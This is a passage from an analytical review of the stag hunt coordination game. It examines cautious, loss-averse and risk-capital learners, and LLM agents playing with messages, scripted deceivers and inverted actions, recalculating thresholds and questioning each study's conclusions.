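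Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026), in *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, argue that the Hypothetical Minds agent can predict a partner well and still make bad choices. In their example, the agent plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a partner that copies its last move. The agent defects for the immediate gain, the partner defects in return, and both keep defecting from then on.

The same thing can happen in a stag hunt if the partner copies the agent's last choice and that choice was hare. The agent predicts that its partner will hunt hare, so it hunts hare too. The partner then copies that choice, and the prediction comes true every time. Liu and colleagues add a step in which the agent reviews each round and calculates its regret, meaning how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while its partner's choice stayed the same. But this regret is zero when both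 players have hunted hare, because the agent would have earned less by hunting stag alone. To escape this pattern, the agent has to consider how its partner would respond in the next round.

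## Learners trained to guard against a partner's failure

An agent that can't tell what kind of partner it has can still protect itself by planning for that partner to fail. Training can build in this caution by making the agent value any action that relies on its partner at less than the action's average payoff. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* trains such agents in a stag hunt on a grid, then disturbs their partners to measure how much payoff the agents lose.

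### What a cautious agent maximises

Suppose an agent expects its partner to take each action a with probability q(a), and its own policy would earn u(a) on average if the partner did so. An ordinary learner maximises the average of u(a). The cautious learner maximises

V = −τ log Σ q(a) exp(−u(a)/τ).

This is the same as letting an imagined adversary choose the partner's probabilities p(a), at a price for moving them away from q(a):

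V = min over p of [Σ p(a)u(a) + τ Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a))].

When τ is high, the adversary stays close to q, and V is close to the ordinary average. As τ falls, V approaches the worst payoff that any of the partner's actions could cause, so a lower τ makes the learner more cautious. The study's experiments use τ in this sense, but its formulas use the reciprocal.

The payoffs are R = 4, T = P = 2 and S = 0. Dividing them by 4, as the study's reward scale implies, makes a shared stag worth 1, a hare 0.5 and a failed stag hunt 0. The table shows how an agent that must choose between stag and hare would evaluate stag on this scale.

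| τ | Value of stag if the partner hunts it 90% of the time | Value of hare | Belief above which stag is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caution | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.993 |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.99995 |

At τ = 0.1, the agent plans as if its partner were almost certain to take hare, though it puts the probability of this at only one in ten.

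Two cautious agents could still hunt stag together if each were certain to do so, because the adversary would have no risk of failure to exaggerate and stag would be worth its full 1. But the study's objective also rewards each agent for keeping its policy slightly random, so there is always some chance that a partner will not hunt stag. In the two-by-two game, with a weight of 0.05 on this randomness, hunting stag together stops being an equilibrium once τ falls below about 0.17. The study gives the weight as 0.05 in its description but 0.1 in its list of settings, and a weight of 0.1 would raise the threshold to about 0.54.

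The cautious equilibrium is not unique in all of the study's settings, although the study describes it that way. At τ = 0.5 and a weight of 0.05, both-hare and both-stag satisfy the definition, so the starting point of learning can still determine which one mildly cautious agents reach.

### How the algorithm learns

The algorithm, RQRE-OVI, estimates how much reward will follow for each agent from every combination of the two agents' actions. Each estimate is a weighted sum of 200 features, built from the agents' positions, what they carry and how far away the nearest stag and hare are. To update the weights, the algorithm works backwards from the last step of the episode:

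1. For each state that a recorded move led to, it computes a pair of policies in which each agent maximises its cautious objective given the other's policy.
2. It works out how much that state is worth to each agent under those policies, again with the cautious objective.
3. It adds the reward from the recorded move and fits the weights to these totals by linear regression.
4. It adds a bonus to combinations it has little data on, so that the agents try them.

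The agents then play the next episode with policies computed from the new estimates. These policies are based on the assumption that unfamiliar parts of the game will turn out well but that partners may fail.

Computing the pair of policies requires both agents' estimates, so the learning is not decentralised. The study also proves a bound on how much either agent could gain, by its own cautious standard, from changing its policy alone. Averaged over episodes, this gain shrinks towards a level set by the algorithm's approximation errors. The bound does not cover how well an agent will do with a partner it has not trained with.

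### A large share of a small return

In the experiment, hares were close to the starting points and stags were in the corners of the grid. After each rewarded encounter, both agents started again with nothing. Pairs with τ of 0.5 or more learned to hunt stag and earned a combined return near 60 per episode. Pairs with τ of 0.05 or less settled on hare and earned about 20. Agents trained with no caution also hunted stag, but their returns fell between those of the other two groups.

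The difference in payoffs explains only part of the gap. A joint hunt pays the pair 8 points and a joint hare encounter pays 4, so 60 points correspond to about seven and a half encounters per episode, and the cautious agents' 20 points correspond to five. The cautious agents met less often even though their food was nearer, possibly because an agent that plans for its partner's worst moves also expects the partner to walk away.

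The study then disturbed the partner by replacing its chosen action, with probability δ at each step, by a fixed one, such as always moving in one direction. The study reports retention, the return at a given δ divided by the return with no disturbance. The most cautious agents kept a large share of their return at every δ tested, while stag hunters' share fell sharply.

But agents that retain a larger share of their return can still earn less. If the hare hunters keep all of their 20, the stag hunters, who start from 60, earn more until they have lost two thirds of their return. At 40 per cent retention, for example, they would still have 24. More generally, the stag hunters earn less only when their retention drops below a third of the hare hunters'. On retention alone, the cautious hare hunters would look better long before that point.

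High retention is also easy to achieve here. Because T equals P, an agent carrying hares gets 2 from every encounter whatever its partner carries, so its return falls only if the disturbance makes encounters rarer. An agent that had learned to carry hares but nothing about its partners would score just as well.

A disturbed stag hunter is a much milder test than a partner that only hunts hare. The disturbed partner still hunts stag whenever it moves as trained, but a stag hunter paired with a hare-only partner earns nothing. A cautious agent would do better with a hare-only partner, but the study did not test that pairing. Each setting also had only one training run, so the exact value of τ at which agents switch from stag to hare is uncertain.

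The evidence for caution is better in the study's other game, Overcooked, where retention is a fairer measure because agents reached broadly similar returns in self-play. At δ = 0.3, moderately cautious cooks retained 60 to 80 per cent, while less cautious ones retained less than 40. When cautious cooks were paired with cooks trained by a method with no caution, they earned up to two or three times as much as their partners. Both cooks receive the same reward for a delivered soup, so this difference must come from the smaller rewards for steps such as filling the pot. It suggests that the cautious cook did more of the work, but not that the pair delivered more soup.

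*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents Via Strategic Risk Aversion* argues that in collaborative games, risk-averse players can reach better equilibria than ordinary players and leave less of the work to others. That may help in a kitchen task, but in a stag hunt ordinary players already have an equilibrium that gives everyone the maximum payoff, so risk aversion can't improve on it when the partner is willing to hunt stag.

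An earlier method shows that guarding against a partner's failure can itself cause coordination to fail. Slumbers, Mguni and colleagues (2023), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems*, had agents maximise their average payoff minus γ times the variance caused by their partners' actions. With R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, and a partner that hunts stag 90 per cent of the time, stag yields an average of 3.6 with a variance of 1.44, so the agent prefers hare once γ exceeds about 1.1. The variance term also penalises outcomes better than the average, which Slumbers and colleagues acknowledge is undesirable.

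On a version of Peysakhovich and Lerer's grid, their cautious agents gathered 19.9 plants and caught 0.5 stags on average, while agents trained with five other methods caught between 26 and 29 stags. The cautious agents also met the stag alone 5.7 times, more often than agents from four of the five other methods, so they were no safer when playing with each other.

Slumbers and colleagues then paired the cautious agents with stag hunters. The stag repeatedly caught the hunters, while the cautious agents gathered plants and stayed safe. Slumbers and colleagues present this as evidence of how risky hunting stag is, but the hunters were willing to cooperate and came to harm because the cautious agents would not join them.

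### Learners that dislike losses

Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes another kind of human caution, called loss aversion. In the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, built agents with these preferences and paired them with ordinary learners. Their stag hunt has R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, so p* is 1/2 without loss aversion.

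They used three types of agent, all of them programs:

- The reward learner, which they call "AI", learns the average reward of each of its own actions.
- The aware agent ("Aware Human") knows the payoffs and doesn't learn. It assumes its partner will make the best reply to whatever it does, and judges the result by prospect theory.
- The prospect learner ("Learning Human") learns a value for each combination of actions and keeps a running belief about its partner. It applies prospect theory only when it chooses.

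A reference point can follow the agent's own recent rewards, its partner's recent rewards or the value the agent has learned to expect. Waldner and colleagues ran each pairing for 50,000 steps with each type of reference point, once with no memory of earlier rounds and once with memory of two earlier rounds.

| Pairing | No memory | Memory of two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Two reward learners | Hare | Stag about half the time |
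| Reward learner and prospect learner | Stag, but hare when the reference is learned value | Mostly stag, but about half when the reference is the partner's rewards |
| Two prospect learners | Stag, but about half when the reference is learned value | Mostly stag |
| Aware agent with any type | Stag | Stag |

Surprisingly, agents that dislike losses hunted stag more than agents that don't. The aware agent assumes its partner will make the same choice it does, so it compares a payoff of 3 for stag with 1 for hare and chooses stag however much it dislikes losses.

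The effect of loss aversion on a prospect learner depends on its reference point, the payoff it is used to. The calculation here weights losses 2.25 times as much as gains, the figure Waldner and colleagues use, and omits prospect theory's other adjustments. If the reference point is 1, the payoff when both hunt hare, going home empty-handed counts as a loss and the belief threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.69. If the reference point is 3, the payoff from a shared stag, every other outcome is a loss, so the extra weight applies equally to both mistakes and the threshold stays at 0.50. Loss aversion should therefore make it harder for a pair to switch from hare to stag, but no easier for a pair to switch from stag to hare.

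Waldner and colleagues' results give little support for loss aversion as the cause of either outcome. Loss-averse preferences changed the prospect learner's choice at most about 0.4 per cent of the time in the stag hunt, though a few changes early in training could still have determined which outcome a pair reached. The prospect learner and the reward learner also differ in what they store. The prospect learner can retain the value of 3 for a shared stag even if most of its hunts have failed, while the reward learner keeps only a single average for stag. To isolate loss aversion, an experimenter would have to run the same prospect learner with ordinary preferences.

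### Risking only what cooperation has earned

An agent can also start out cautious and take more risk as its partner proves reliable. *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for this called ARCTIC. The agent keeps a running total of how much payoff it is willing to lose, which is its risk capital ε. The paper's stag hunt has R = 1, T = 3/4, P = 1/4 and S = 0, so p* is again 1/2.

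In each round, the agent plans as if its partner were one of two kinds. With probability 1 − ε, the partner does whatever is worst for the agent. With probability ε, it rewards cooperation, hunting stag in later rounds if the agent hunts stag often enough now. The agent plays the best reply to this mixture, then updates its capital:

ε ← min(ε + u − v, 1).

Here u is the average payoff of the agent's policy against what the partner did, and v is the most the agent can guarantee itself, which in this game is the 1/4 it gets from hunting hare. The capital grows when the agent does better than v and shrinks when it does worse.

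The aim is to ensure that, whatever the partner does, the agent's expected total falls below what hare would have guaranteed by no more than its starting capital. The agent must therefore never risk more than it has. If it hunts stag with probability α, its expected loss in a round can be as high as α(P − S), so α must be at most ε/(P − S), or 4ε with these payoffs.

An agent that always uses this maximum and starts with a capital of 0.1 hunts stag with probability 0.4 in the first round. If its partner only hunts hare, its average payoff is 0.15, which is 0.1 less than hare guarantees. This uses up its capital, so it hunts hare from then on and its total loss stays at 0.1.

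Suppose the agent's partner is willing to hunt stag but cautious. The partner hunts hare in the first round, and in each later round it hunts stag with the probability that the agent used in the round before.

| Round | Capital at the start | Agent's chance of stag | Partner's chance of stag | Agent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
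| 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

From round 8 on, both players always hunt stag. Roman and colleagues prove that a player can safely raise its probability of cooperating exponentially when its partner reciprocates. Starting with less capital therefore delays steady cooperation by only a few rounds, however long the game lasts.

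The agent recovers in rounds 2 and 4 only because T is larger than P. It took hare while its partner hunted stag, and the extra payoff rebuilt its capital. If T equalled P, as in the grid experiment above, a hare hunter would never earn more than v. The agent would run out of capital in round 1 and never hunt stag again, even though its partner was willing. To avoid this with the same partner, it would have to start with more than 0.25, the amount it loses in a failed hunt.

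The published algorithm can risk more than the run above because its best reply also counts the future rewards of cooperation. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a long game, the best reply under Roman and colleagues' condition is to hunt stag with certainty once the capital reaches about 0.03, even though a failed hunt loses 0.25. The bound on losses is therefore looser in practice than the update rule suggests.

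The losses in the experiments were nonetheless small. Roman and colleagues trained neural networks to play 100 rounds, with three training runs for each kind of agent. The table shows the row agent's total payoffs. The ordinary learner is A3C, which learned to hunt stag.

| Agent | With an ordinary learner | With a hare-only partner | With its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 99.53 | 0.13 | 99.53 |
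| ARCTIC, starting capital 0 | 94.31 | 24.85 | 27.02 |
| ARCTIC, starting capital 1 | 95.19 | 24.60 | 73.36 |
| Hare-only agent | 74.84 | 25.02 | 25.02 |

With no starting capital, two ARCTIC agents mostly waited for each other and earned little more than hare hunters do. A starting capital of 1 raised ARCTIC's payoff by 46 points when it played another ARCTIC agent, and lowered it by only 0.25 points when its partner hunted only hare.

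The ordinary learner bore most of the loss from ARCTIC's caution. When paired with an ARCTIC agent that had no starting capital, it earned 78.61 instead of 99.53, while ARCTIC lost only about 5 points. Both losses are consistent with about 21 rounds in which ARCTIC hunted hare while its partner hunted stag alone. Each such round lowers ARCTIC's payoff by R − T, or 0.25, and its partner's by R − S, or 1.

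If an agent's partners are all either ordinary learners or hare-only agents, ARCTIC with a starting capital of 1 earns more than an ordinary learner unless over 85 per cent of those partners are ordinary learners. It also earns much more than a hare-only agent when its partner will hunt stag with it, and about 0.4 points less when its partner won't.

The most cautious agents on the grid behave like that hare-only agent. They stopped hunting stag during training, before meeting any stranger, and if their policies are fixed, a willing partner can't get them to start again. ARCTIC with enough starting capital begins by hunting stag and gives it up only after its partner has failed to join in. With no starting capital, it begins with hare and hunts stag only once it has gained something from its partner. These differences matter only when the same two agents meet repeatedly. In a single encounter,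 ARCTIC has no experience of its partner, so its starting capital alone determines how much it risks.

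## Language-model agents with messages and unreliable members

Most of the agents described so far learned what to expect from their partners by playing the same game thousands of times. A large language model usually plays the stag hunt without such training. It reads the rules in a prompt, writes out its reasoning and names an action. Its expectations come from its general training, the wording of the prompt and the record of earlier rounds in the prompt. Playing doesn't change its weights, so it starts each new game with the same expectations.

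General training leaves models with very different tendencies to cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In prisoner's dilemmas and similar games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5 per cent. Rates also differed between models from the same developer, rising from 8.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Scores in six coordination games were much closer, between 0.62 and 0.85. Only two of those six were stag hunts, so the scores are weak evidence of how often each model hunts stag.

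Text in the prompt can also create a false expectation. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had groups of four models play a ten-round public goods game, in which players pay into a shared pot and can punish one another. Before this game, some groups played shorter ones, including prisoner's dilemmas, and received written lessons about them from another model. These groups earned 153.6 tokens on average, compared with 251.1 for groups that played the same games but received only bland advice. One agent cited a lesson from the prisoner's dilemma as its reason for defecting from the first round. Like HOP's belief after self-play, the lesson described an earlier situation and misled the agent in a new one.

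### Four players who must all hunt stag

In October 2025, Madmoun and Lahlou also reported results from a four-player stag hunt. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10. A hare hunter always gets 3, and a stag hunter gets 0 if anyone hunts hare.

With one partner, p* would be 0.3. With three partners who each hunt stag independently with probability q, stag pays 10q³ on average, which exceeds 3 only if q is above the cube root of 0.3, or about 0.67. A player that is 60 per cent sure of each partner should hunt hare, because the chance that all three hunt stag is about 22 per cent.

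If a player instead expects its partners to all make the same choice, it needs only a 30 per cent chance that they will hunt stag to justify doing so itself. The table compares this game with two others that researchers have given to language models.

| Players | Stag hunters needed | Shared stag, hare, failed stag | Confidence needed in each partner if they choose independently | Confidence needed if partners all act alike |
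|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 10, 3, 0 | 67% | 30% |
| 5 | 3 | 4, 2, 0 | 39% | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 20, 12, 0 | 94% | 60% |

Madmoun and Lahlou used Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. In some games, each player could send the group one word before choosing.

| Group | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with one-word messages |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
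| Two pairs from the same model families | 52.2% | 100% |

If the 0 per cent is the share of rounds in which everyone hunted stag, one model that always hunted hare would be enough to produce it, so the figure needn't mean that all four models distrusted one another. The pairs' average earnings of 17.9 points over three rounds fit this reading. They imply that about half the players hunted hare in the failed rounds, as would happen if one pair hunted stag and the other didn't. The prompts didn't tell players which models their partners were, so the pairs can't have relied on knowing that they matched.

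In rounds where the players cooperated, 73 per cent of the messages were the word "stag". "Together" and "cooperate" worked less well, probably because they don't name an action. But the prompt for the message also told players to send something that would help them coordinate. Without a test that kept this instruction and hid the messages, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the words the players received.

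Madmoun and Lahlou say that GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same pattern, but those tests used the public goods game, so they don't show whether the stag hunt result holds for other models.

### When a message should change a belief

Economists call messages like these cheap talk, because sending them doesn't directly affect payoffs or bind the sender. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) summarises the standard view that cheap talk can help players reach a cooperative equilibrium when their interests align, but has no credibility of its own when the speaker's interests diverge from the message.

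Bayes' rule shows how much a message should change a player's beliefs. Suppose a player thinks each of its three partners has an even chance of hunting stag, and that every stag hunter will say "stag". If every hare hunter says it too, the message carries no information, and the expected payoff from hunting stag is still only 1.25. If only a quarter of hare hunters say it, the player's estimate of the chance that a partner who says it will hunt stag rises to 80 per cent. If all three partners then say it, the expected payoff from hunting stag is 5.1, which makes stag the better choice.

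In this game, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by lying. A player who wants to hunt stag gains by saying so, which gives the others some reason to believe it. But there is also an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages, so no player has a reason to send one message rather than another.

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested messages in a game where a hare hunter does gain by lying. Their two-player stag hunt has R = 5, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so a hare hunter gets 2 more points if its partner hunts stag. Paired copies of the same small model played ten rounds, with or without one-sentence messages. The table shows how often players changed their action from one round to the next.

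| Model | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.3% | 10.1% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 80.5% | 14.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.7% | 11.5% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 25.1% | 24.6% |

Across this and three other games, messages also made players choose the cooperative action more often, by between 18 and 23 percentage points.

Changed beliefs can't explain all of this. Without messages, Qwen alternated between its two actions almost every round, even in a game where one action is better whatever the partner does. Messages may have worked partly by interrupting this pattern. When Lorè and colleagues replaced the partner's message with irrelevant text, Qwen's expected switching fell by 7.4 points, compared with 12.9 for the real message. But when they labelled the irrelevant text as the partner's, switching rose by 8.2 points, so Qwen's switching also depended on who the text seemed to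 come from.

The effect of messages on the models also depended on what the partner had just done. Compared with a message about mutual benefit, a self-interested message made Gemma's choices less steady after the partner had cooperated, but steadier after the partner had defected.

### A member who says "stag" and hunts hare

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, June 2026) tested what happens when a message is false. In computer science, a "Byzantine" part of a system is one that may behave maliciously. The experiment used the four-player game with payoffs of 10, 3 and 0, but in some groups a program took over one or two players and always said "stag" but hunted hare. In another version, the program hunted hare only half the time.

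One hare hunter makes a successful hunt impossible, so a group success rate of zero follows from the rules. The other members' choices are more informative, and the table shows how often they hunted stag over 20 games for each condition.

| Round | No deceiver | One deceiver | Two deceivers | One that hunts hare half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% | 100% | 97% |
| 2 | 91% | 43% | 23% | 62% |
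| 3 | 86% | 43% | 30% | 50% |
| 4 | 86% | 27% | 30% | 48% |
| 5 | 85% | 38% | 33% | 48% |

El Mir and colleagues counted the games in which an honest model hunted hare in every round after the first betrayal. Many models did so, but others kept hunting stag. The researchers repeated the test with three line-ups of four players and with larger groups.

| Model | Switched to hare for good, four players | Switched to hare for good, five or six players |
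|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 45 of 45 games | 28 of 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34 of 34 | 29 of 31 |
| GPT-4o | 27 of 27 | 10 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 of 17 | 8 of 14 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11 of 44 | 0 of 32 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3 of 13 | 1 of 32 |

Four of the models behaved consistently across group sizes, but GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched much less often in larger groups. GPT-4o's perfect record with four players includes 12 games in which it hunted hare from the start, before anyone had deceived it.

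In the original line-up, Mixtral and DeepSeek earned 2.42 points per round, about what a player gets by hunting stag once and then hare in every later round. Qwen and Llama earned 0.45.

Trying again after one betrayal can be reasonable. With four rounds left, a player that hunts only hare will earn 12. If it tries stag again and all four hunts succeed, it will earn 40. If the first attempt fails, it can still earn 9 by hunting hare in the last three rounds. Another attempt is therefore worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 10 per cent. The players didn't know how many rounds remained, which gave them some reason to keep trying.

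This is harder to defend after four failures. In the fifth round of one game, Qwen wrote that the same player had consistently hunted hare. It then wrote that the group's repeated cooperative words "might indicate a growing trust" and hunted stag again. It had the evidence to correct its belief but gave the words more weight than the actions.

El Mir and colleagues say that honest members detect the betrayal within one round. That seems right for Mixtral and Claude Sonnet, whose reasoning mentioned betrayal in about 90 per cent of cases across all the experiments. Qwen and Llama mentioned it in only 16 to 21 per cent, so they may often have failed to detect it.

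### Who can hear whom

El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages each player could see, this time without a deceiver. In a ring, each player sees its two neighbours' messages. In a star, one central player sees everyone's messages and the others see only the central player's. Only some groups received a description of these limits. The table shows how often all four players hunted stag.

| Messages each player sees | Prompt describes who sees what | Prompt doesn't mention it |
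|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' (ring) | 5% | 100% |
| Central player's only (star) | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation collapses because players reason about what they can't see, not because they lack the missing messages. The groups that coordinated perfectly in a silent ring support the claim that missing messages aren't the cause. The claim about players' reasoning is less certain, because the prompts differed in other ways. The prompt that described the limits also told players to consider what unseen players might have said and asked, "Is it safe to cooperate?" The other prompt left out the number of players and hid the past actions of anyone whose messages the player couldn't see.

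A player in the silent ring might therefore have mistaken its two neighbours for the whole group. With two partners, it would need to be only 55 per cent sure that each would hunt stag, and with one partner, as in the star, 30 per cent. It would be wrong about the group's size but still make the right choice, because everyone else was hunting stag too. If one of the unseen players were a deceiver, the same mistake could lead it to keep hunting stag without reward.

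In the first row of the table, success differed by 30 points between two wordings of the prompt, even though every player saw every message in both. In the main experiment, which used a third wording, success was 77 per cent. Madmoun and Lahlou's 96.7 per cent, from the same four models, is therefore not a stable measure of what one-word messages achieve. El Mir and colleagues also set the models' sampling randomness close to zero, so 20 games with the same line-up provide less evidence than 20 independent games would.

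El Mir and colleagues also put a deceiver in the star. Honest members hunted stag 13 per cent of the time when the deceiver was in the centre and 28 per cent when it was elsewhere. In a star with a description of its limits but no deceiver, they hunted stag 24 per cent of the time. El Mir and colleagues say that the two weaknesses compound each other, but a deceiver outside the centre seems to have made little difference.

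### Members whose actions are inverted

A group can also fail because some members' actions don't match their decisions. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with seven models: DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 5.0, GLM-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. Each group consisted of copies of one model. The players chose in turn, and each could see the choices announced before its own. A simulator secretly reversed certain members' choices, then had the same model write a justification for the new choice.

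In the main version, at least three of the five players must hunt stag for the hunt to succeed. A successful stag hunter gets 4, a failed one gets 0 and a hare hunter always gets 2. Liu and colleagues recorded whether the group would have succeeded with its original choices and whether it succeeded after the inversions.

| Members inverted | Success with original choices | Success after inversion |
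|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 77.8% | 12.3% |

Actual success fell by 84.9 points between the two rows. Success calculated from the original choices fell by 19.4 points, which reflects the players' changed decisions. The remaining 65.5 points are the mechanical effect of the inversions. If all five players choose stag, inverting two choices leaves three hunters, which is enough, but inverting a third makes the hunt fail regardless of what the players believe.

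This separation is imperfect because the original choices came from players who had already seen inverted ones, and there were no five-player groups without inversions for comparison. The prompt also told players to help the group coordinate on the best equilibrium, which may have kept them choosing stag for longer.

The honest members kept choosing stag and earned less than the 2 points per turn they could have had by always hunting hare. They averaged 1.70 points per turn with three members inverted and 1.44 with four. The high rate of success with original choices therefore shows that many players still tried to cooperate, but not that they had adapted well to their partners.

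Liu and colleagues describe the inversions as corrupted communication, but the announcements accurately reported the actions used to calculate payoffs. If the simulator changed a member's stag to hare, it showed the other players "hare" and scored that member as a hare hunter. The test therefore resembles playing with a partner that acts against its own intentions more than playing with one that lies. Isolating the effect of false messages would require changing what players see but not what their partners do.

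The players did respond to the announcements they saw, choosing stag about 50 percentage points more often when all the earlier ones were stag than when none were. A simple rule that compares the share of stag announcements with the belief threshold matched 83 per cent of honest members' choices. Rules that also used earlier rounds did slightly better. They matched up to 96 per cent of GPT-5.2's choices but only about 62 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's.

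### Ten copies without messages

Seeing more of what partners do doesn't always improve coordination. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, November 2026) reports on a stag hunt with ten copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. Each agent gets 20 if all ten hunt stag, 12 for hunting hare, and nothing for hunting stag if any other agent doesn't. If each of an agent's nine partners independently hunts stag with probability q, stag is the better choice only when q⁹ is above 0.6, which requires about 94 per cent confidence in each partner.

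The players couldn't send messages. After each of 20 rounds, they learned whether the hunt had succeeded and how many players had hunted hare. Ilami and Heydari varied how many other players' past actions each player could see. They scored groups on total reward, with later rounds counting slightly less. On this scale, a group that always hunts stag scores about 2,566 and one that always hunts hare scores about 1,540.

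Groups averaged 2,082 when players saw nobody else's actions and 2,408 when they saw everyone's. The seven amounts of information tested, with 12 runs each, showed no significant trend. Most runs in which players saw nobody else's actions did about as well as those in which they saw everyone's, which suggests that a few bad runs lowered the average for that condition.

Seeing individual actions may have made little difference because players already knew from the group summary exactly how many others were hunting hare. When success requires everyone, the most useful fact is whether anyone is hunting hare, and individual actions added only who the hare hunters were. Players did tend to copy those they could see, but copying changes little in groups where nearly everyone hunts stag.

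Ten players met this demanding threshold without messages, even though Madmoun and Lahlou's four never did. One likely reason is that copies of the same model, given the same prompt, tend to choose alike. A player that expected this would need only 60 per cent confidence that the rest would hunt stag. Another is that the players were told in the prompt that everyone earns far more when the group coordinates on stag. Neither guarantees steady play, since the same Qwen model switched actions almost every round in the two-player game of Lorè and colleagues.

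The arrangement of the observation links made no significant difference either. Groups with two tight clusters joined by a bridge had the highest average, 2,536, but this could be chance.

Information had clearer effects in other games. It helped when players had to choose numbers that added up to a hidden total, or find out whether an untested option gave a higher payoff. It hurt when players had to avoid crowding into the same bar, and in a public goods game, where the group scored 9,299 with no information about individual players and 5,514 with full information. Each token a player contributed to the public good returned only half a token to that player, and players who saw others contributing little copied them.

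### Cooperation among copies as a test of adaptation

When copies of one model cooperate, they may be responding to one another or following the same habit. Huynh, Pham and colleagues tried to distinguish the two in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026). In their game, which is not a stag hunt, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player adds 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep what they have left. Otherwise, they lose everything with a probability stated in the prompt.

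When this risk is above one half, the game partly resembles the stag hunt. The group does best when contributions just reach the target, for example when each player gives 20, but everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium. Unlike a hare hunter, a player who gives nothing can still benefit if the others reach the target.

Huynh and colleagues tested whether players stopped giving when it couldn't help them. In one test the risk was zero, so there was nothing to protect. In another, a model played with five scripted partners that never gave anything, which made the target impossible to reach. The table shows the average number of units each model gave.

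| Model | Zero risk | Zero risk, told that only its own payoff matters | With partners that never give, while the target still looks possible | With the same partners, once it is clearly impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 13.6 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 17.8 | 12.1 |
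| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 19.6 | 11.1 |

Four of the five models contributed when the risk was zero, and three of those four contributed far less once the prompt stated the goal. Their cooperation was therefore partly a default response to unclear instructions.

The results with scripted partners are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna did adapt, in that they almost stopped giving once the target was out of reach. But Gemini adapted late. If it gives 2 per round and its partners give nothing, the target becomes impossible after six rounds. Gemini gave slightly more than 2 per round until then, so it seems to have stopped because success was impossible, not because its partners' record made success unlikely. Claude and GPT-5.6 Luna gave much less over the same period. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept giving even when their contributions could no longer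 make any difference.

Groups of six Gemini players reached the target in all 60 games, but when one Qwen3-235B player replaced one of the six, they succeeded in only 11 of 30. Qwen usually gave 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so its earlier behaviour gave its partners no warning. The Gemini players gave exactly their share, which left the pool 2 units short. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 coped better with the same replacement because they tended to give more than they needed to. In a stag hunt that requires every player, extra effort by some cannot make up for one who defects.
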